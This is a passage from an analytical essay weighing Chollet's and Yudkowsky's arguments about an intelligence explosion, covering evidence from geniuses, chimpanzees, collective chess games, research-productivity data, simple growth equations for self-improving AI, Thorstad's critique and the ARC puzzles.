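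So the situation claim holds as a claim about speed, because a mind needs feedback from its surroundings and some of that feedback is slow. Chollet's further conclusion, that improving the brain alone achieves little, doesn't follow. A LessWrong commenter compared it to arguing that a faster processor can't speed up your computer unless you also upgrade the keyboard and mouse. The comparison is quite fair for tasks limited by computation, such as simulating the weather, but not for tasks limited by the speed of input, such as typing a letter. To apply it to AI research, we would have to know how much of the work is limited by slow feedback from outside.

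### Geniuses and the range of possible minds

Chollet's evidence for the environment claim was that people with very high IQs don't solve problems that everyone else had thought unsolvable. Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Crivello added that many physicists around 1905 had tenure, colleagues and laboratories, yet Einstein discovered special relativity before any of them while working as a clerk in a Swiss patent office. This is a good reason to think that circumstances aren't the whole explanation. But Chollet's claim was about what usually happens to very intelligent people, so a few famous exceptions don't refute it.

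Yudkowsky's own reply doesn't depend on how much geniuses achieve. He argued that all humans have nearly the same brain design. Suppose a new mental ability required ten separate genes, and half the population had each one. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favor the combination strongly. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has the genes they require. Einstein must have had the same machinery as everybody else with slightly different settings, not a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky called humans "one tiny little dot" among possible minds.

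He then argued that we would expect the most gifted human to be someone like von Neumann whether or not a much larger and faster mind could do extraordinary things. Von Neumann's life is therefore very weak evidence either way, and the inference from the best humans to the best possible minds fails. Chess and Go programs were already counterexamples to any general rule of that kind.

The range of human intelligence is still some evidence about small improvements, because a seed AI would start out only slightly better than humans. The careers of very intelligent people would be a reasonable guide to its first steps if a slightly better brain were its only advantage, but a poor one if it could also think much faster or run as many copies. A LessWrong commenter made the related point that people's achievements depend on things like social class and motivation, which either don't matter for a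 computer or would count as part of its intelligence.

Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet about individuals but disagreed about populations. He noted that an algorithm could already beat most people on IQ tests, and he expected one to score 300, or whatever the maximum is, before long. He didn't think this would mean much, and cited William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he argued that *Homo sapiens* has made significant progress in 200,000 years, so if you could simulate a larger population of average people at higher speed, you would speed up scientific discovery. Unlike I. J. Good's argument, this one doesn't require a machine smarter than any human.

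Barak also disliked treating AI as a new species with a mind of its own. People once prayed to sun and sea gods because the weather was dangerous and unpredictable, and they stopped regarding the weather as conscious when they learned to model it. He thought we should study AI the same way, by checking that computing systems stay within set limits. He still saw a real chance that people would create a technology that eventually destroys them.

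Magnus Vinding, a philosopher skeptical of a sudden takeoff, questioned whether the range of human intelligence is really so small, using chess as an example in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). A novice has an Elo rating of around 800, and the highest rating any human had reached was 2882. Computers first beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, using about a million times more computing power. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate only about 3600, which would put the best human much closer to perfection than to a novice.

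Vinding's point is a useful correction to the picture of humanity as a tiny dot, but it concerns how well people perform, while Yudkowsky was talking about how brains are built. Most of the distance between a novice and a champion comes from practice and teaching, which fits Chollet's emphasis on upbringing. Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play, and science and engineering may have none close to the human level. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game.

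Yudkowsky also attacked the environment claim. Chollet had written that there was no sign of our opportunities outpacing our abilities. Yudkowsky asked whether that meant technology would be no better in a hundred years than it is today. If it will be better, he argued, there are opportunities that nobody has taken yet. Chollet could say that they have to come in order, since each advance makes the next one possible. Yudkowsky answered that a more powerful mind might then work through them much faster.

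This argument is good as far as it goes, but it depends on how much of each step is thinking. If an advance takes two years of thought and two years of building and testing, even an instantaneous thinker still needs two years to build and test it. When Yudkowsky turned to what a superhuman AI might do, he mostly asked whether it could absorb the whole internet, beat the stock market, or solve protein folding and build its own biological machines. These possibilities are worth considering, but listing them doesn't show that thinking is the main thing holding people back. Chollet hadn't shown that it isn't, either. His claim that surroundings limit progress still holds for some kinds of progress, but both sides needed evidence about which kinds.

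### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's favorite reply was to apply Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so by Chollet's reasoning no human could ever walk on the Moon. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body and surroundings, and a brain with smarter parts should have more trouble coordinating them. Yet humans are far more capable than chimpanzees. An argument that would have ruled out humans must be wrong somewhere, so this is a good test of validity.

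He also used chimpanzees to make a positive case that big differences between brains lead to big differences in power over the world. This argument is much weaker, as one of his own examples shows. He wrote that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He expected an even larger gap between humans and chimpanzees. But people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people in 2017. The difference came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge, which was Chollet's point.

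Henrich's even better example is Lieutenant Isaac Strain's 1854 expedition across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama. Strain led 27 men and ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but they couldn't make working spears, fishhooks or canoes, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toxic toad. Six died before a British team, with Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the rest. The Cuna had lived well in the same forest for centuries, and so had monkeys with much smaller brains. Henrich concludes that human tools and know-how come mainly from each generation learning what the last one knew, adding a little and passing it on, rather than from individual brain power. Eventually a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone.

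Henrich calls such groups "collective brains" and argues that larger and better connected populations accumulate knowledge faster. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* extends the comparison, arguing that an innovation no more depends on a specific innovator than a thought depends on a specific neuron. This closely resembles Chollet's comparison of a researcher to a transistor.

Experiments with children give some support. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts how Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children a wide range of tasks. The two groups did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did far better on social ones. So humans may have started out with a special talent for learning from each other, rather than with greater general problem-solving ability. But the children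 were still developing, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The tests may also be too crude to measure intelligence well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012).

Vinding argues that a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees can't open again. Humans went from having no symbolic language and no accumulating technology to having both, and a species can take that step only once. Machines could improve on what we have, but they couldn't start from zero again. "Zero" is a little too strong, since *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes simple forms of accumulating culture in animals. I also doubt that a step has to start from zero to be large.

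 The printing press didn't give people language, but it changed how fast knowledge spread.

All this considerably strengthens Chollet's argument. The chimpanzee comparison can't show what a better brain achieves by itself, because humans also have a culture that chimpanzees lack. But this doesn't establish his conclusion. A chimpanzee that grew up in a Cuna village still wouldn't learn to build canoes, so using culture at all requires a certain kind of brain. If capability is the product of brain and surroundings, a better brain gains more as its surroundings get richer. An AI also wouldn't be in Strain's position, because it could start with much of what people have written down.

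Henrich's theory even gives a reason to expect a lot from machines. If knowledge grows faster in groups that share it well, machines that share it better than people do should have a large advantage. Yudkowsky pointed out that every newborn human has to start learning from scratch, because people can't copy and paste what they know the way programs can.

### One mind against many

In his civilization claim, Chollet argued that a superhuman AI would still be a single mind, and so could no more design a better AI than one human could. Yudkowsky tried to state the premise behind this, that no single agent can get much further alone on any problem civilization works hard on. This is false as a general rule. Civilization worked hard on chess, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo Zero likewise surpassed human players at Go. Yudkowsky wrote that if designing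 AI is an exception, Chollet has to explain why.

Yudkowsky also listed advantages an AI might have in this work: a larger and faster brain, a direct connection to its own computing tools, and perhaps a special aptitude for programming, which evolution never gave humans. He accepted that human intelligence depends heavily on external tools, but he saw no reason for that to slow down a mind with much better access to them.

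Yudkowsky's other example was a 1999 chess game that Kasparov played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the opposing team. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, explain that the World Team voted on each move, with advice from four coaches aged 14 to 19 who made their recommendations independently. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, when 51% of the team voted to resign, according to the organizer, Microsoft (1999). Yudkowsky's point was that one brain had beaten thousands. People can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing, so a thousand of them together are much less than a thousand times as capable as one. A machine might therefore outdo a large group with far less total brainpower.

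Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same game. He considers the World Team stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. He gives much of the credit to one of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, who collected everyone's ideas and kept the best. From move 10 to move 50, the team played her recommendation every time, even when the other three coaches disagreed. Kasparov later said he had really been playing against Krush's management team, but Krush rejected this and stressed how much other people had contributed.

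More recent games have had mixed results. In 2025 more than 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). A year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a team of around 70,000 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*).

These games support Yudkowsky's modest point that a group's intelligence isn't simply the sum of its members' intelligence, but they are poor evidence about research. A chess team has to agree on one move at a time, and a single expert can keep the whole position in mind. Scientists can divide a problem into thousands of parts and work on them separately, and no one person knows how to make everything that goes into a modern computer. Krush's role also suggests that a group's strength depends greatly on how well somebody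 organizes it, and an AI might be good at that too.

The civilization claim therefore holds up as a description of how people have produced knowledge so far, and Henrich's work makes it more convincing than it was in Chollet's essay, but it doesn't prove that no single AI could outdo a profession. Chollet could have answered Yudkowsky's challenge by saying that AI design, unlike chess, needs expensive experiments, new chips and the work of many other industries. That would have been a serious answer in 2017, but the dispute would then have depended on how much those needs slow progress, which neither of them had measured.

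## Is progress linear? The dispute over growth

Chollet's linear-progress claim doesn't depend on his view of brains. If bottlenecks and counter-reactions always hold self-improving systems to linear progress, the intelligence of the first superhuman AI hardly matters. This claim is also the easiest to check, because we have long records of how science and the economy have grown.

### Chollet's evidence from science

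Chollet (2012) had already made the argument five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming*. He compared the resources going into science with the results. The number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. He saw no matching growth in understanding, and argued that physics was not 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought our knowledge of algorithms was only a few times broader. He objected that the paper and patent counts often used to show exponential progress mostly track how many people work in science. In 2017 he added that medicine had made linear progress on essentially all its measures for decades.

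He argued that this happens because the first researchers in a field take the best discoveries. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that add up to the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so exponentially growing resources only offset the growing difficulty, and progress stays linear.

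His own numbers don't fit this conclusion. An exponential decline shrinks by the same proportion each time, so after 801 and 310 the third researcher should have achieved about 120. What the model really implies can be worked out. Suppose researchers take every discovery whose impact is more than *λ* times its cost. On average they spend 10,000/(6*λ*²) points of effort and gain 10,000/(3*λ*) points of impact. Setting the effort equal to 100*k*, the amount that *k* researchers have, gives

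$$\text{total impact} \approx 816\sqrt{k}$$

for roughly the first 16 researchers. The first three should therefore achieve about 816, 338 and 260, which is close to what Chollet found. Four times as many researchers achieve twice as much in total. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, so does their total impact, at half the rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries. That makes an S-shaped curve, not a straight line. Chollet did say that he had no data, and he told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

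Chollet also modeled an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the next one but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and its progress fades "like that of a frustrated grad student". Progress could stay linear only if the AI's resources grew exponentially. Chollet allowed that progress might be exponential at first. But he assumed the ceiling, and its height depends entirely on the factor, which he chose not to estimate. All the discoveries together are worth twice the first if each is worth half as much as the last, but a hundred times the first if each is worth 1% less.

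Chollet later added a note to this essay citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, according to their explanation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy gives the example of a physicist who might have to choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Clancy explains that Collison and Nielsen then estimated how often a discovery from each decade would win such a comparison.

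In his 2019 interview, Chollet described the resulting graph as flat across physics, biology and medicine. He said science consumes exponentially growing resources and produces linear progress. He guessed that deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, was following the same pattern, with more and more papers, each mattering less.

The survey is decent evidence that the very best discoveries haven't become much more important, but weak evidence about total progress. Each field gets one Nobel Prize a year, so a decade with ten times as many worthy discoveries wouldn't receive more prizes. Asking which of two discoveries is more important also doesn't show whether the difference is 1% or a factor of a hundred. And the graph stops at the end of the 1980s, because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by the time of the survey. Clancy reports that before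 the 1970s about 90% of awards went to papers from the previous 20 years, while by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. That could mean that recent discoveries are less impressive, or that the prize committees have a longer backlog.

### World GDP and the choice of scale

Yudkowsky thought a glance at world GDP, the value of everything the world produces, refuted Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. In MIRI's reply, he pointed out that output can keep growing only if every necessary input keeps up or people find a way to do without it. He wrote that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy is still growing and didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

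According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, US GDP per person has grown steadily by about 2% a year for a century and a half, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years multiplies income by about 19. If income had instead risen each year by 2% of its original level, it would only have quadrupled. So Chollet's rule does not hold for all complex systems.

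GDP is not the same as problem-solving ability, though, and Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress looked linear. He blamed human bureaucracies for getting in their own way, which he didn't expect to happen inside a single unified agent, and he thought physics might be running out of things to discover. He offered no evidence about bureaucracies in the reply, saying only that it would be a much longer discussion.

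Boaz Barak disagreed with both of them and wrote that scientific progress *has* been accelerating, because scientists use earlier progress to make more. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Chollet had already accepted that this happens, but he thought the growing difficulty of research canceled it out. Examples like Barak's can't show which effect is larger.

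Part of the disagreement comes from using different scales. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) quotes Felten on chess programs, whose Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. The straight line seems to support Chollet, but the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds against a fixed opponent. A 100-point lead on the Elo scale means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.78 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78 again, so a gain of 1,000 points multiplies them by about 316.

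Medicine has the same problem. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) notes that US life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Among women in whichever country leads the world, it has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Both trends are linear, as Chollet says, but an exponential fall in death rates produces a linear rise in life expectancy. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so each time medicine halves the death rate at every age, a 70-year-old becomes about as safe as a 62-year-old used to be, and people gain about eight years of life.

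### The growing cost of research

A more useful question than which scale to use is how much research it took to keep any of these lines going. Bloom and his three co-authors, all economists, studied this in a working paper that came out two months before Chollet's essay. They defined research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{number of researchers}}$$

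and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage, this ratio would stay constant. In nearly every case, Bloom and colleagues found that it had fallen a long way:

| Area | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
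| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Cotton (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |

The chip figures concern Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued throughout the period, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy as a whole growing at the same rate.

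This strongly supports half of Chollet's claim, that research gets harder and science has needed exponentially growing resources. But in most of these cases, those resources produced *exponential* progress. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and they say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

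Critics have questioned whether ideas themselves are getting harder to find. The blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends heavily on which companies are included. With Intel alone, research productivity fell 347-fold instead of 18-fold, so perhaps some companies just got worse at research. (The paper's most cautious estimate still shows an eightfold fall.) *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a slowing car, whose speed alone doesn't show whether the road has become rougher or the engine needs repairs. The bureaucracies Yudkowsky blames would be a problem with the engine, meaning how research is done rather than how hard the ideas are to find.

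Asterisk reports a more direct test, published in 2025, in which Teresa Fort and colleagues compared companies' patents with their research spending. Patents per dollar at the average company had risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data were so noisy that they could rule out only a large fall. "Breakthrough" patents per dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Other research found that less productive companies had gained market share from more productive ones. On this view, companies still find ideas as easily as before, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth.

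The first result probably wouldn't impress Chollet, since he regards patents as a measure of effort and would expect a steady number per dollar. The breakthroughs are harder to dismiss. But weak competition seems an unlikely explanation for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors that manufacturers had actually fitted on a chip.

In "Additive Growth" (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon challenged the assumption that growth is exponential. He argued that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, apart from rare breaks after which the amounts get larger. This is the closest thing in economics to Chollet's claim that progress is linear. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a few decades. Growth of 1.5% a year multiplies productivity by 1.56 in 30 years, and equal yearly additions starting at the same pace multiply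 it by 1.45. Over a century the figures are 4.4 and 2.5, but breaks that enlarge the additions would narrow that gap. Even if Philippon is right, the additions stayed constant while research effort grew enormously, so they don't show what would happen if research effort grew differently.

### Outside inputs and closed loops

The equation that Bloom and colleagues use to make sense of their data can settle much of this dispute. Let *y* be the logarithm of capability, so that capability multiplies by about 2.7 each time *y* rises by 1. Then

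$$\frac{dy}{dt} = I\,e^{-by}$$

Here *I* is research input and *b* measures how fast problems get harder. If *b* = 1, doubling capability halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces. Bloom and colleagues estimate *b* at 3.4 for the US economy and 0.2 for computer chips.

The equation has the same form if *y* is instead scientific progress as Chollet measures it, because he also thinks that difficulty grows exponentially as a field advances.

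Suppose first that the input comes from outside and grows exponentially, as *I* = *I*₀*e*^(*gt*), because governments and companies keep hiring more researchers. Starting from *y* = 0, the solution is

$$e^{by} = 1 + \frac{b I_0}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Eventually the exponential on the right dominates, and *y* rises linearly at a rate of *g*/*b*. For chips, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year and *b* is 0.2, so *y* should rise by about 0.34 a year. The observed rate was 0.35.

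If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate would have dropped from 35% to about 21% after ten years and to about 9% by 2014. So Yudkowsky could correctly point to exponential growth, and Chollet to diminishing returns, in the same history.

Now suppose that capability itself supplies the input, as it would for an AI that does all the research on its successors. Let *I* = *e*^(*ay*), so that a 1% gain in capability raises research input by about *a*%. The equation becomes

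$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{(a-b)y}$$

and everything depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*. If they are equal, *y* = *t*, which is a straight line. Otherwise, the solution is

$$e^{(b-a)y} = 1 + (b-a)\,t$$

In the following table, *b* = 1 and time is in years. All three loops start at the same pace, and each number is the factor by which capability has grown.

| Feedback | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 10 years |
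|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 36 |
| *a* = 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| *a* = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | – |

With *a* = 1.5, capability becomes infinite after two years, at *t* = 1/(*a* − *b*). That is physically impossible, so some limit missing from the equation must slow growth before then. With *a* = 0.5, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, and after ten years it is a sixth of what it was. Capability has still grown 36-fold by then, so large gains are possible even with diminishing returns.

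The straight line in the first case has a slope of *g*/*b*, which doesn't depend on *a*. Two technologies could therefore have identical linear histories while people supplied the research, then behave very differently once they started to improve themselves. This means Chollet's inference from the history of science to self-improving AI fails even if every graph he cites is right. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's appeal to GDP can't establish that an explosion would happen.

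In reality, some of the input to science has always come from its own progress, because richer societies can afford more scientists and better computers make each scientist more effective. But the input also grew because the population did, as Karnofsky emphasizes in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*. If outside growth and feedback together produced a straight line, the feedback must have been too weak to sustain that line alone, so *a* was smaller than *b*. Chollet could fairly claim this as evidence about civilization up to 2017. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because people could never turn a better computer directly into more researchers. If an AI can do research, buying more computers adds researchers directly, and *a* could be much larger. Researchers have since tried to estimate whether *a* exceeds *b* for AI research, and AI companies have begun to measure whether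 their own work is speeding up.

### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against explosive growth. He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't given strong enough evidence for it, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

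Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest take longer and longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking. He grants one exception. Human researchers need ever longer to learn what others have already found, whereas machines are very good at storing knowledge. But he says even slightly diminishing returns would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

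This is a good argument that *b* is greater than zero, but the dispute is about whether *a* is greater than *b*. Thorstad himself notes that many defenders of an explosion already include diminishing returns in their models. His computing example, the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips, also supports him less than it seems to, because Bloom and colleagues single out chips as having especially *weak* diminishing returns. Productivity fell so far because the industry's research effort grew so quickly.

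Thorstad also requires faster growth than Chalmers did. He points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, since at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take only 20 years, which is well within what Chalmers meant by "soon", so linear growth in *y* would be enough if it were fast.

He doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware in any case. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat computing power as intelligence, and it suggests that faster chips alone might give only weak feedback. His other evidence includes Elo ratings in chess and Go, but progress there looks linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic.

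His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. One of Yudkowsky's guesses can be checked the same way. He suggested that AI might progress 50 times faster if its researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers and couldn't run new experiments in physics or biology. If they kept working in the same way, everything other than thinking would have to take up only about 2% of their time today. This seems far too little for a field in which people often wait for programs to finish running. Yudkowsky did expect the researchers to adapt by choosing smaller experiments, which would help, but he had no measurement of how much.

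In the equation, a bottleneck means that *a* doesn't stay constant. A loop could begin with *a* above *b*, accelerate for a while, and then slow down as steps that can't be sped up take a growing share of the time. Thorstad's example is world population, which for a long time grew faster than exponentially. A famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, while the United Nations projection he cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Chollet's S-shaped curve is thus a sensible forecast of how an intelligence explosion would eventually end. But population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and no one in 1900 could have worked out how much growth remained just from knowing that it must eventually stop.

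## 2019 to mid-2024: a new definition of intelligence, and models trained on human writing

In 2017 Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, but he didn't explain how to measure the kind of intelligence he did believe in. He proposed a way in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks, whereas intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills.

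Chollet distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building the solution in, as IBM's engineers did for chess with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game while hardly generalizing at all. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its release to the public, weaker players had found reliable ways to win.

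### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are whatever knowledge the learner starts with. For each task, the core of his formula is

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

He averages this over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value, and lowers the result for a learner that only sometimes succeeds. A task counts only if the learner reaches a fixed level of skill. Generalization difficulty is the distance between the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly and one that also handles new cases. If the two are the same, the task requires no generalization and contributes nothing.

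Chollet measures all these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and a system starts out with 200 of those bits built in. Its prior knowledge is 0.2. If training supplies the other 800 bits, its experience is 0.8, and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A slower learner with the same starting knowledge might have to see much of the information several times, which could bring its experience to 1.8. Its denominator would then be 2, so it would score half as much for the same skill. A system with the whole solution built in scores zero, however well it performs. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and says other definitions may be equally valid.

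By this measure AlphaGo Zero was not very intelligent. Its 4.9 million games of self-play would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour without a break. But Yudkowsky's argument depended on how strong AlphaGo Zero became and how little time it took, not on how many games it needed. Chollet's formula leaves out speed and computing power, so a machine that learned from the same examples a thousand times faster would get the same score. He notes that a version of the formula could include both.

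An AI that inherited everything its predecessor had learned would have more prior knowledge, so it could score lower on Chollet's measure while being much better at designing AI. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that machines become better designers. Yudkowsky had anticipated this sort of disagreement over words in MIRI's reply, telling Chollet to "call it what you like" if he didn't want to call such a gap in ability an intelligence gap. The definition is therefore useful for finding out how machines learn, but it can't settle how powerful they could become. That also depends on whether AI research requires learning efficiently from little data, or whether developers can make machines skilled enough at it by training them on more.

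### What survived from 2017

The new paper keeps the idea that all intelligence is relative to some range of problems. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna but can also climb Mount Everest and swim the English Channel, so they are general in a sense, yet they would be useless in most of the universe. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a flat map, but they are so bad at finding the longest route that they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

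However, he now accepts his critics' point that the no free lunch theorem's assumptions don't fit the problems that matter in our universe. He also no longer denies that general intelligence exists. He calls it a spectrum, and sees no reason in principle why people couldn't build systems that generalize better than humans or over a wider range of tasks. He still rejects "universal" intelligence, meaning ability at any task that anything in our universe could practically tackle. An intelligence explosion doesn't require universal intelligence, so it is compatible with this version of his claim about generality.

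The situation claim changed even more. In 2017 Chollet used the reflex that steadies our eyes when our heads move as evidence that a human brain needs a human body. In 2019 he mentioned the same reflex, but said that such innate knowledge is too specific to matter for human-like AI unless somebody wants to build an artificial human body. The body has almost no role in the 2019 theory, but upbringing still has one, because a better sequence of lessons lets the same learner acquire more skill.

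### The first ARC puzzles

To apply the definition, Chollet made a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. He published 800 and kept the other 200 private so that nobody could prepare for them.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, choosing its size and the color of every square. The test-taker gets three attempts, and an answer with even one wrong square counts as wrong. In one puzzle, the first grid contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off in a new direction. There are no instructions, so the test-taker has to work out from the examples that the line should bounce.

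Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have at birth or soon after, such as basic geometry, how to count to about ten, and the fact that objects hold together and some things act toward goals. None of the puzzles uses language. He aimed to give people and machines roughly the same prior knowledge and very little experience, so that a higher score would reflect more efficient learning.

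Chollet acknowledged the test's weaknesses. Three people with high IQs had tried the puzzles, and at least one person had solved each puzzle, but he had no large study of human performance and had not shown that a high score predicts success at anything else. He recalled that in 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell had expected progress in chess to lead to much broader abilities, and warned that his own hopes might "prove fully incorrect" too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the test might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

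The score also doesn't measure efficiency directly. It is the share of puzzles solved, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Still, the test improved on the 2017 argument because it made Chollet's view testable.

### Learning from text

Over the next few years, large language models acquired a wide range of skills without having a body or a childhood. They learned mostly by predicting text. By 2024 they could write computer programs, translate, and solve about 95% of the problems in a standard set of school mathematics questions.

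The situation claim combined a body, physical surroundings and a culture, which people normally have together. Language models separated them by absorbing an enormous amount of human culture without a body, and they write fluent essays. A feral child, who has a human body but no human culture, never learns to speak. So many intellectual skills do not require a fitting body, and the strong form of the situation claim is wrong.

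Some researchers think the lack of a body will still limit language models. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarizes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that these models lack grounding, planning and interaction with the physical world, and that researchers should instead build systems that learn from such interaction. This concern is serious for a household robot but less so for a system that designs software, although research also requires waiting for experimental results.

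Chollet could reasonably reply that the training text was the model's upbringing and the internet was its environment. But this reduces his claim that intelligence is situational to the much weaker claim that a mind has to get information from somewhere, which Yudkowsky never disputed.

Chollet's claim about civilization held up better, because language models became capable by learning from the knowledge stored outside brains that he had emphasized. A model with the same design but no human writing to learn from would have had none of these skills. This is strong evidence that the stored knowledge contains much of what makes people capable.

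It also fits a question Yudkowsky asked in MIRI's 2017 reply, which was why anybody should assume that our general problem-solving abilities can't be "compressed into a database for initialization". He was thinking of the human games that the original AlphaGo started from. A network that has compressed much of the internet into its weights is quite close to the database he described, though he didn't predict language models and put more weight on AlphaGo Zero.

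Both Chollet and Yudkowsky could therefore claim language models as evidence. One can argue for Chollet's view that a model trained on human writing copies what civilization knows, and will stay near that level until people write something new. Yudkowsky's view would be that human writing is only a starting point, as human games were for AlphaGo, and that a machine can go on to learn things nobody has written down.

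The skills of the early models couldn't decide between these views, which differ only about what happens once a model has learned most of what people have written. Knowing more medicine than any doctor wouldn't decide it either, since that is also true of a good library. Better evidence would come from three kinds of test:

- **New results.** If human writing is a ceiling, models should rarely solve problems that no person has solved. If it is a starting point, they should do so more and more often, at first in fields where a computer can check the answer.
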